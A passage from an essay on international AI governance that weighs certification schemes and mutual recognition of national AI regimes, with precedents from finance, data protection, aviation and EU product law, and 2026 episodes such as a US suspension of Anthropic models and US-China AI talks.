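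Certification could require enforcement, so a state that kept importing from C would lose its own certificate. Members of an agreement usually prefer to let others impose costly sanctions. This requirement would make sanctions the default, and members would have to decide collectively to avoid them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch and more fragile. If one key market left, the others would have to cut off trade with it or weaken the requirement, and a few such departures might reduce the agreement to its voluntary version or end it.

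The proposal leaves the choice of standards open but outlines one option based on licensing. National regulators would license the training and release of models that use more than a set amount of computation in training, such as 10²⁴ operations. They would also license the companies that train these models and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The model limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU currently presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, though Trager and colleagues expect it to be adjusted as training becomes more efficient.

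The scheme combines a common minimum standard with national supervision, much as aviation does. States can recognize each other's supervision because an outside body has checked it against that standard. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly because an international inspector with access to a developer's methods might pass them to a rival state, by accident or on purpose. A state that has too few experts, as Iceland did in bank supervision, could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

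The scheme needs agreement on which risks to cover, what the minimum standards are and who judges compliance. Trager and colleagues make it conditional on sufficient international consensus about minimum standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in others. In the full proposal, Trager and colleagues allow six months after a summit to agree on the structure, and note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on aviation in about a month in 1944.

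The IAIO scheme also assumes that leading AI states would already have begun to regulate, probably through licensing or something similar. That has largely not happened, and the IAIO would now have little American supervision to certify. This makes the scheme less realistic than it was in 2023.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation and finance as evidence that this approach could work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, and the share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Aircraft also became much more reliable over the same period, so the aviation agreement can explain only part of the decline in accidents. The FATF figure measures compliance, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is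 hard to assess.

The import ban might conflict with trade law, but Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules let states restrict trade to protect life, health and essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A ban may have to pass a necessity test, which depends on how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is available. An agreed international standard would make the ban easier to defend.

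This reply is persuasive for a ban on dangerous models, but less so for a ban on ordinary goods. If a factory in C used an uncertified model to design a water pump, the pump would be no more dangerous, and the exporter could argue that banning the model would be enough. The security exception also gives states less freedom than it appears to, since a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether a state had met the exception's conditions. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped design the pump. Certifiers can trace timber through each company that handles it, but a factory can download a model and leave no visible trace of it in its products. States could avoid most of these problems by limiting the ban to models, AI services and chips.

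Critics might also object that the scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which may be among the most dangerous. Trager and colleagues give three reasons to start with civilian AI. First, companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, whereas arms control tends to be slow and often fails. Third, civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones, and could indirectly make military systems safer because armed forces use civilian technology.

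These are good reasons for the order of work, but a government could still help a company evade the standard by moving its project under government authority, which would exempt it. The agreement could reduce this risk by treating any model as civilian once a company sells it or uses it to build products for sale. Models that stay inside a military program would still not be covered.

The most serious problem is a state too powerful to exclude. If the United States had no certificate, the other members would have to stop buying from most of the leading AI companies and might lose access to American chips. This would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries more say in the organization, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by reserving board seats for leading nuclear states. They also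 suggest letting a small group of states start without the others, which might give the absent states a reason to negotiate.

Reserved seats might make membership more attractive, but they would also give more influence over the standards to the states with the most to lose from strict ones. Starting with a small group works only if its members control something outsiders need. Port states could put pressure on ship registries because shipowners needed access to the ports more than the ports needed ships under any particular flag. A group that included the United States would have similar leverage over most countries. A group without it would have some leverage from the size of its markets, but probably not enough to enforce a complete ban. It would do better to begin with conditions its members could realistically apply, such as excluding uncertified models from government contracts.

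### Whether a race is likely with few home states

Developers have fewer places to go than shipowners do. According to Trager and colleagues' report, the United States produced 16 significant machine learning systems in 2022, the UK eight and China three, and no other country produced more than two. The count is old, but companies in the United States and China still build most frontier models. A developer needs researchers, investors, electricity and very large numbers of chips, and a small state cannot provide all of these by passing a lenient law. A mass departure to lightly regulated islands, as in shipping, therefore seems unlikely.

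A company can benefit from threatening to leave even if it never does. If A has one leading developer, its officials may grant a concession because they cannot be sure that the threat is empty. Having few home states makes this worse in one respect, because a state that loses its only frontier developer loses the whole industry, while a ship registry that loses one ship still has thousands.

Home states can also weaken their rules even if no developer relocates. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may do this to give their own companies an advantage over foreign rivals. The United States and China could each do so for strategic reasons, even if neither recognized the other's regime. A rule that fixes each developer's home state would not prevent this. Both countries would have to accept the same minimum standard, and each would need a way to check that the other complied.

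Some pressures, however, discourage weak rules. A company under strict rules has a reason to want its competitors under them too, and Trager and colleagues cite the belief that this helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Developers may also fear that a disaster at a careless competitor would turn the public against the whole industry, as accidents did with nuclear power. If one government loosens its rules to gain an advantage, others that expect to deal with it for years can notice and respond, so the advantage may not last.

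Evidence from the American states is mixed. California and New York dropped outside evaluation, but Illinois requires it, and New York chose a shorter reporting deadline than California's. The states do not seem to be racing toward the weakest regime, but they do not accept each other's laws, so their experience does not test mutual recognition.

A developer can move part of its work more easily than the whole company. It could leave its headquarters and researchers in A and rent a data center in C for its riskiest training and tests. If recognition depended on the place of training, A's supervisor might have no authority over that work, and C's might have no one able to inspect it. A rule based on control would keep A responsible, but A's inspectors would still need C's permission to enter the data center. B should therefore recognize A's regime for such a model only if C has already agreed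 to let them in.

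## Reviewing, suspending and withdrawing recognition

B's inspectors may have full access when B recognizes A's regime and lose it a year later. A's legislature can weaken the law, and A's supervisor can lose its budget or its best staff, without any change to the agreement. B therefore needs a way to notice such changes and, if necessary, stop relying on A's regime.

The threat of withdrawal also gives A a reason to keep its word. In the earlier example with invented numbers, A gained 12.5 by dropping below the shared floor while B kept to it, and lost 22.5 once both were below it. Suppose these are yearly amounts and A's government faces an election in two years. If B checks only every two years, the government can weaken its rules just after a check, gain 25 and leave the consequences to its successor. If B checks every six months and the agreement collapses at the first check, the government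 gains about 6 and then loses about 34 before the election.

### Swiss stock exchanges and an unrelated treaty

A state can also use the power to withdraw recognition for purposes unrelated to the regime it recognized. From January 2018, EU investment firms had to trade most shares on EU venues or on foreign ones that the European Commission had found equivalent. Many Swiss shares also traded in the EU, so without such a finding EU firms would have had to stop buying them on the Swiss exchanges, where most of the trading took place. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017), the Commission found that Switzerland met all four of its conditions, which covered supervision and enforcement, rules on which shares may trade, information for investors, and the prevention of insider dealing and manipulation.

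The Commission nevertheless limited this decision to one year and wrote that any extension should depend in particular on progress towards a treaty on Switzerland's wider participation in the EU's single market. A year later, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) confirmed that Switzerland met the same four conditions but extended recognition only to June 30, 2019. By then, negotiators had completed a draft treaty and the Swiss government had opened a domestic consultation on it. The Commission let recognition expire because of the lack of progress on the treaty, according to Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019).

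The Commission was using recognition as leverage, because Switzerland could not have kept it by supervising its exchanges better. The Commission cited the integrity of EU markets as a reason for the short extension, but it did not explain how the treaty would make a Swiss exchange safer.

Switzerland had prepared for the expiry with a countermeasure its government adopted seven months earlier, on November 30, 2018, and announced in *Federal Council brings measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure into force* (2018). From July 1, 2019, the measure barred EU venues from trading the shares of Swiss companies, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019). The EU's trading duty applied only to shares that also traded regularly in the EU, so once EU venues had stopped trading Swiss shares, EU firms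 could legally keep buying them in Switzerland.

The countermeasure kept trading going, but the law firm Loyens & Loeff reports in *Look back* that EU firms sometimes paid higher fees and that Swiss companies could no longer list their shares in both markets. In March 2024 the EU narrowed its trading duty so that it no longer covered most Swiss shares. Switzerland lifted its ban on May 1, 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025), but was still seeking recognition. The barriers had lasted almost six years without producing the treaty, which Switzerland had stopped negotiating in May 2021.

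### Courts and transatlantic data transfers

In the Swiss case, the Commission ended recognition of a regime it had found adequate. In two disputes over personal data, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ended recognition that the Commission wanted to keep. Companies can send personal data from the EU to another country without further safeguards if the Commission has decided that the country protects the data adequately. The Commission made such decisions for two American arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2000 and Privacy Shield in 2016. The court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and legal redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

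The court's reason concerned the protection that the arrangements were supposed to provide, and the United States could respond by changing its surveillance rules and giving Europeans a way to complain. American officials have objected that the EU holds them to a stricter standard than its own members' intelligence services, which lie largely outside EU law. That objection does not make the court's concern a pretext, but it is a reason to check whether a host state that withdraws recognition over a fault tolerates the same fault at home. If it does, it will find it hard to convince others that it acted for safety reasons.

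The cases began with complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. If governments alone had been able to challenge recognition, the Commission and the US government could have kept either arrangement in force because trade depended on it. An AI agreement could likewise let people in B ask a court to review B's reliance on A.

Courts are a slow safeguard, however. Schrems first complained in June 2013, and the judgment came more than two years later, when Safe Harbor was fifteen years old. The rulings took effect at once, and companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

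The Commission recognized a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French politician, on September 3, 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

The General Court judged the arrangement by the circumstances of 2023, when the Commission approved it, so the ruling could not settle whether later changes in the United States had undermined the arrangement. In January 2025, for example, the American president removed three members of a privacy oversight board that is part of the safeguards, leaving it without a quorum. The Commission has to respond to such changes itself. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* that the ruling confirmed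 the Commission's power to keep reviewing the arrangement. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can act much faster. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. Ireland's regulator suspended flights of the aircraft on March 12, citing the loss of two within months, according to the Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did the same for Europe that evening. By then, regulators in China, Indonesia, Australia, Singapore and elsewhere had taken similar action, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019).

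The home regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not yet grounded the aircraft. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) lists the corresponding foreign directive as "None". On March 13, Boeing (2019) said it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft's safety but recommended that the FAA suspend operations of the worldwide fleet of 371. The FAA did so that day.

Critics could have pointed to EASA's commercial motive, because Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. But EASA also had a strong safety reason. More than one in 200 of these aircraft had crashed within five months, and nobody could yet rule out a shared cause. The suspension also hurt European airlines that had bought the aircraft, and regulators with no stake in Airbus had made the same decision.

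EASA could act quickly because it had issued its own certificate for the design, even though it had relied heavily on the FAA's work. It suspended flights of one type of aircraft and kept accepting other American designs. A second order, EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), covered foreign organizations holding an EASA certificate. An AI agreement could copy this by having B issue its own approval for each model, based on A's tests. B could then suspend one model's approval without ending the agreement.

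EASA also waited ten weeks longer than the FAA to let flights resume. It reviewed the flight controls itself and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft before clearing it on January 27, 2021. The two regulators set nearly the same conditions, so the second review changed little about the aircraft, but Europe no longer had to rely on the FAA's assessment of the repair. Few host states could do the same for a frontier model. EASA already had engineers and test pilots because it certifies Airbus aircraft, whereas most countries have no frontier developer and little experience testing frontier models.

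### Clauses for an exit

The second Swiss decision had a political purpose, but an AI agreement could still use its monitoring clauses. The European Commission based its finding on the Swiss rules in force on the day of the decision, undertook to monitor changes, and planned regular reviews. It could also start a special review early and repeal the decision as a result. It planned cooperation arrangements for EU and Swiss supervisors to exchange information.

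The decision did not require Switzerland to announce changes in its law. Switzerland's own exchanges must tell their supervisor if the facts behind their authorization change, and they need its approval before making a material change. A and B could adopt a weaker version of this rule, in which A gives B 90 days' notice before it amends a recognized rule, raises a threshold or cuts its supervisor's budget. B could then decide whether it could still rely on A before the change took effect. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, so a host state that waited for an annual report could easily miss a major change.

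The agreement should also list the grounds on which B may suspend recognition, such as a weaker law in A, a refusal to admit B's inspectors, a concealed incident or a supervisor's failure to act on a known danger. For each suspension, B should have to name the danger, show that it treats its own developers the same way, and state what A or the developer must do to have the suspension lifted. In the Swiss case, the Commission could not have met the last requirement by naming a problem the exchanges could fix.

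B will often have to decide whether to suspend a model before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a dangerous model in use would cause B 200 units of expected harm a week, and suspending a safe one would cause 10 units a week through lost services. B should then suspend the model if it puts the probability of danger above about 5 percent. Weak evidence can therefore justify a brief suspension. B should need better evidence to extend the suspension, because it will have had more time to investigate.

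An appeal has to be fast to be useful. B could give its reasons in writing within three days and let an independent panel decide within two weeks, while the suspension stays in force. The panel would need access to classified test results, or B's officials could defeat any appeal by citing secret evidence. Both A and the developer should be able to appeal, since a developer may lose its customers over a fault in A's law.

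The agreement must also provide for customers who already use the model. If A has merely relaxed a reporting deadline, B could bar new customers and give existing ones several months to switch. If thieves can use the model to attack hospitals, B may have to cut off access at once, perhaps with an exception for an earlier version. Some hospitals might also depend on the model, so B's health authorities need to know which ones do before B suspends it.

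When recognition ends, the recognising state's own rules normally apply again. It therefore has to keep enough staff and technical skill to enforce them, which reduces the savings from recognition. A state like Kenya, which places no binding duties on developers, would have no such rules to apply. If it withdrew recognition from the EU's regime, developers' models would be just as lawful there as before.

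### How often to review

According to 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI, the leading AI model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks, so a two-year review cycle spans about fifteen such periods. The number of leading models could be lower if a few held the lead for much longer. The number of releases that matter for safety could be higher, because a model can be dangerous without leading.

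The figure describes models and does not cover laws. A's tests can become inadequate for a new model even if A's supervisor is as competent as before, so B should review those tests more often than it reviews A's legal system.

| Method | What it can catch | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Gradual decline in A's law or supervision | Too slow for new capabilities | A's regime as a whole |
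| Review at each major release | Dangers that A's current tests miss | Heavy workload | A's test methods |
| Automatic suspension after a serious incident | A danger that has already appeared | Discourages reporting | One model or developer |

A fixed expiry date forces B to review A's regime even if nobody has complained. It also lets B end recognition by doing nothing, as the Commission did with Switzerland. Drafters could limit this by requiring B to publish its review before the expiry date and to renew recognition if the review finds that A still meets the conditions. If the review is late, one short extension would protect developers from the delay without letting B postpone the review indefinitely.

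Reviews at each release keep pace with the technology but could overwhelm a small authority. If six developers each made four major releases a year, B would have to complete a review about every two weeks. It could manage this only by asking a narrow question, such as whether A's tests cover the new model's capabilities. Developers might also describe a major release as an update, so the agreement should define one by measurable changes, such as a large rise in a capability score or access to new tools. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, wants authorities to revisit a model's risk rating after updates and safeguard failures, and to rate the model as the developer will deploy it, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

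Automatic suspension avoids the delay and political pressure of making a decision during a crisis. But if every incident report shuts a developer out of B's market, the developer has a strong reason to interpret "incident" narrowly, and A's supervisor has a reason to agree. Suspension should instead be automatic only when the developer conceals an incident or fails to contain it, and officials should decide in other cases. A developer that reports promptly could also receive a shorter suspension.

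The Hugging Face intrusion shows a further limit. Automatic suspension could not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI detected it only after it had ended. B also could not have removed the research model from its market, because OpenAI never sold it. B could have suspended OpenAI's other models until the company improved its containment. This would also be leverage, but it would serve a safety purpose, and OpenAI could end the suspension by fixing the fault.

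### Models whose weights are public

Suspension works best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse requests from B or switch the model off. It works much less well once the developer has published the model's weights because, as Biometric Update points out, nobody can recall weights that have left the provider's control. Anyone can copy them, run the model on private computers without contacting the developer, and train it further to remove its safeguards.

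B could still order companies to stop offering the model, ask download sites to remove it and exclude it from government contracts. These measures would reduce ordinary use, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would probably ignore them. If people had made 10,000 copies and officials deleted 99 percent of them, 100 would remain, and anyone with one of these could make thousands more. Grounding aircraft is easier because regulators know where the aircraft are, and airports can stop them from taking off.

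B's last effective chance to refuse such a model is before publication. If B accepts A's tests for models on a developer's servers, it should not automatically accept them for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. It could require a second test and a waiting period, during which other participating states could object. This would protect B only if A also made the developer wait, since people in B could download weights published anywhere. Developers can also publish weights by accident or lose them to thieves, so the agreement needs rules on security as well as on planned releases.

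### The 18-day shutdown

Recognition also does not guarantee that a model will stay available. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable resumed on July 1.

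Anthropic believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. It also wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and that none of the testers had found a method that broadly defeated them, yet the UK still lost access to the model.

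It is hard to tell how far safety explains the directive. A jailbreak is equally dangerous whatever the user's nationality, and the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the controls for everyone else. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary described the two weeks of talks as a way to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had already quarreled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But the United States had no licensing law for models, so export controls on foreigners may have been the fastest legal tool available.

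Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to require a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. After the dispute, it promised the government early access to future models. Bove reports that it also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. A recognition agreement could use such a scale to decide which safeguard failures justify a suspension, provided the companies did not control the scores.

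Foreign governments had little influence during the shutdown. The EU had to negotiate with Washington rather than with Anthropic, and even the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the UK and the EU were both seeking exemptions. European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Washington had made no commitment by June 22.

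If B recognizes A's regime, it lets A's models into its market, but A can still stop their export. B could ask for advance notice, written reasons and temporary access for hospitals and network defenders. A would probably reserve the right to act without notice in an emergency, so B's essential services would need a substitute. Anthropic's older models remained available in June, but a broader directive could have covered those too. A safer substitute would be a model from another home state, or one with published weights that B could run on its own computers, because A could not switch off either.

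## Whether recognition gets past a deadlock between states

Clauses on review and withdrawal are useful only if two states reach an agreement. Supporters of mutual recognition argue that it is easier to agree on than a common rulebook, because each state keeps its own rules. Their best evidence comes from the European Community, the EU's predecessor, which turned to recognition after years of slow progress on detailed common rules.

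### Cassis de Dijon and the reform of 1985

In the 1970s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing detailed rules for one product or profession after another. Every member state had to agree to each text, so a single government could block it. The directive on architects' qualifications took from 1967 to 1985 to adopt.

The Court of Justice opened another route in February 1979. A German retailer wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol, but German law required such liqueurs to have at least 25 percent. The German government argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs could get people used to drinking. The court replied that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and that a label would show buyers this one's strength. It ruled that Germany had no valid reason to exclude a drink that producers lawfully made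 and sold in France. A state could still block a product to protect public health or consumers, but it had to justify doing so.

In May 1985 the member states adopted a new way of writing common rules for products. They would agree only on essential requirements, mainly for health and safety, and leave the technical details to European standards bodies. A manufacturer could follow those standards, in which case its product was presumed to comply, or prove in another way that the product met the essential requirements. Every state then had to admit the product. A state could withdraw a product it found dangerous, but the Commission would check whether the withdrawal was justified.

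Recognition did not end the deadlock alone, and majority voting may have done more. From July 1987 the Single European Act let governments adopt most single-market measures with about 71 percent of the weighted votes instead of unanimously. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the twelve member states has a 90 percent chance of accepting a detailed draft, independently of the others. All twelve accept it in only 28 percent of cases. If a shorter text raises each state's chance to 97 percent, all twelve accept it in 69 percent of cases. But if only nine of the twelve votes are needed, even the detailed draft passes in 97 percent of cases. No body can bind the United States or China to an AI rule by majority vote.

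The method also relied on a common court. A company that met a barrier could sue in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling that bound the government. From 1983, states also had to notify the Commission of draft technical regulations and wait before adopting them, so that others could object. Even so, national officials turned away foreign goods often enough that the EU passed a law in 2008 requiring them to give written reasons. The EU replaced it with a stronger law in 2019.

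Recognition was weakest for dangerous products. In 1986 the court considered a French requirement that woodworking machines protect workers from their own mistakes. Germany relied more on training workers to use the machines correctly. The Commission could not show that German machines protected French workers equally well, so the court let France keep them out. Member states dealt with the problem in 1989 by agreeing on essential safety requirements for machinery. Two AI regimes could differ similarly if one required safeguards inside the model and the other relied on developers to monitor users.

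### Managed mutual recognition

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis calls the European approach "managed" mutual recognition, because the states attached conditions to it and limited its scope. They harmonized some rules beforehand, began with a narrow range of products or services, let host states keep emergency powers, and had supervisors oversee each other. States can adjust each of these conditions as they gain or lose trust. She considers harm to third parties a reason for extensive harmonization beforehand, usually close to the level of the strictest states. Where one country's public tolerates more risk than another's, she recommends a long period of confidence-building.

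Australia and New Zealand recognize each other's rules for most goods without a common court or legislature. Since May 1998, companies have been able to sell most goods in one country if they can lawfully sell them in the other. Either country can suspend this for up to twelve months if it sees a threat to health, safety or the environment. The two governments initially left out medicines, hazardous chemicals and road vehicles, among other goods. They later tried to create a joint regulator for medicines but gave up in 2014. Two unusually close allies therefore made recognition work for ordinary goods without the European institutions, but they kept separate regulators for medicines.

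Recognition also has a political drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. State B has a voice in writing the common rule in an international body, but it has none in A's legislature, which can change A's rule at any time. If a model that A approved injures someone in B, B's voters cannot remove the officials responsible. Nicolaïdis argues that people may come to see this as just as much of an infringement on sovereignty as a transfer of power to an international body. A government that rejects a global AI standard to protect its independence might give up more of that independence by agreeing to recognition.

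### What recognition can and cannot settle

Two states may disagree about how much risk to accept, how developers should measure and limit it, or whether to trust each other's supervisor. Recognition can get past a disagreement over method, because each state can keep its own method and accept the other's result. It can't settle a disagreement over how much risk to accept unless the stricter state accepts less protection or the more lenient one tightens its rules. Distrust of a supervisor makes recognition harder, because a state would have to rely on officials it distrusts.

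Supporters of recognition can reply that states do not need a full agreement. One state can unilaterally recognize another's rule for a single duty, without asking a parliament to ratify a treaty. Governments that would spend years arguing over how to define a dangerous model might still accept each other's incident reports within months.

But the states then argue about whether their regimes are equivalent instead of about a common text, and this argument can become more personal. Negotiators can word a common text vaguely enough for both governments to claim success. An official deciding whether A's regime is equivalent must say yes or no, and a no is a public judgment on A's laws and inspectors. The question also comes up again whenever A amends its law or cuts a budget. In the woodworking case, there was no common text on machine safety, and the Commission and France went to court over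 whether German machines protected workers as well as French ones.

The table gives a rough judgment of how far AI powers disagree on each point.

| Pairing | Level of safety | Method | Trust in the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies, such as the UK, Canada and Australia | Little dispute | Some dispute | Little dispute |
| The EU and the United States | Serious dispute | Some dispute | Some dispute |
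| The United States and China | Some dispute, probably less on catastrophic risks | Serious dispute | Very serious dispute |

### Close allies

The UK, Canada and Australia worry about similar dangers, and their institutes already plan joint work on evaluations. They mainly need to agree on practical matters, such as which version of a model to test and how to score its answers. Recognition could remove most of these differences, but the three countries are hardly deadlocked, and they impose few binding duties on developers that recognition could waive.

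The UK and Japan have a harder problem with the United States, where most of the developers they want to supervise are based. Both signed the Paris Declaration of November 9, 2026, which commits its signatories to a shared framework for evaluating models, but the United States did not. Six days later, all three signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The UK and Japan can cooperate with Washington on chips and with Paris on safety tests, but recognition among allies won't bring American developers under a common safety rule.

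### The EU and the United States

The EU and the United States disagree about whether frontier developers should have any binding duties. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance accused Europe of "excessive regulation" and criticized its laws on data protection and online platforms, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's non-binding declaration, while China was among the about 60 countries that signed. In November 2026, President Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

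Recognition fits the US position better than a global rulebook, because Washington would not have to adopt anyone else's rules. But the EU would need an American regime to recognize, and the federal one consists mainly of voluntary early access to models for cyber tests. If the EU treated that as equivalent to the AI Act's binding duties, it would lower its own level of protection. American developers would gain relief from European rules, but Washington would have almost no federal duties to waive for European developers in return.

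The Commission could instead consider recognizing the AI rules of individual American states. EU data protection law already lets it recognize a single territory or sector within a foreign country. A similar power for AI would let it accept New York's incident reports, for example, without an agreement with the federal government. New York's officials would still have to share those reports, and a future federal law could displace the state law.

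The two sides could also reduce some duplicate work. At the time of the 2025 summit, the Commission's vice president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, agreed with industry that Europe had "too much overlapping regulation". The EU and the United States have accepted each other's tests of radio equipment for decades while quarreling over other rules, and they could do the same for a narrow set of AI tests. That would save developers money but would not resolve the dispute over binding duties.

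### The United States and China

After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Roytburg (2026) reported on September 24, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue.

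The governments formally announced the dialogue a day or two later, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost the same apart from the name. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Each government could keep its own term because neither had promised more than to talk and set up a channel.

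Progress since then has been slow. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help with disagreements over method. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November and that senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly.

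Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the White House gave no details of their content, timing or application. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments had also promised a session of the dialogue by November, but they don't appear to have announced a separate one for that month.

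Some observers think the United States and China already agree about the gravest dangers of AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a Geneva security policy center, finds the same four concerns across very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. It also describes emerging agreement on testing before release and on extra scrutiny for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. This is reasonable evidence that officials worry about similar things, but weaker evidence that they would accept similar rules, because the examples include draft bills, voluntary company frameworks and an American order that rules out mandatory licensing.

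Trust is the larger obstacle. Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" and called America's technological lead the best defense against them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. An American official who waived a test because of a Chinese safety certificate would be acting against the rest of US policy on Chinese AI, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to distrust American certificates.

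Even the incident channel needs a short text that both governments agree on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied files from a Chinese server without damaging anything would fit Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's description. The governments can't avoid this choice by recognizing each other's definitions, because each needs to know what the other will report.

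Aviation offers some hope for recognition between the United States and China. In 2017 their aviation regulators agreed on procedures for accepting much of each other's work on aircraft safety, building on decades of contact and a shared minimum standard from ICAO. The agreement reduced duplicate work while letting each side make its own decisions. China used that right after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The American regulator cleared the aircraft in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

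Rival states have also agreed to common limits and allowed inspections. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and their inspectors visited each other's sites for 13 years. Neither country had to trust the other's regulators or judge its laws equivalent to its own. An AI treaty would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find copies of a model. Still, the example suggests that the United States and China might make more progress by agreeing on a few narrow common rules, such as one on isolating models during dangerous tests, than by recognizing each other's regimes.

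Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still considers the talks useful for understanding risks and building confidence. If they lead to an exchange of test methods, each country could run the other's tests on its own models and compare the difficulty of the tasks without revealing how its best models scored. That would be a modest start on the question of method, and neither country would have to trust the other's certificates.

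### Starting with a small group

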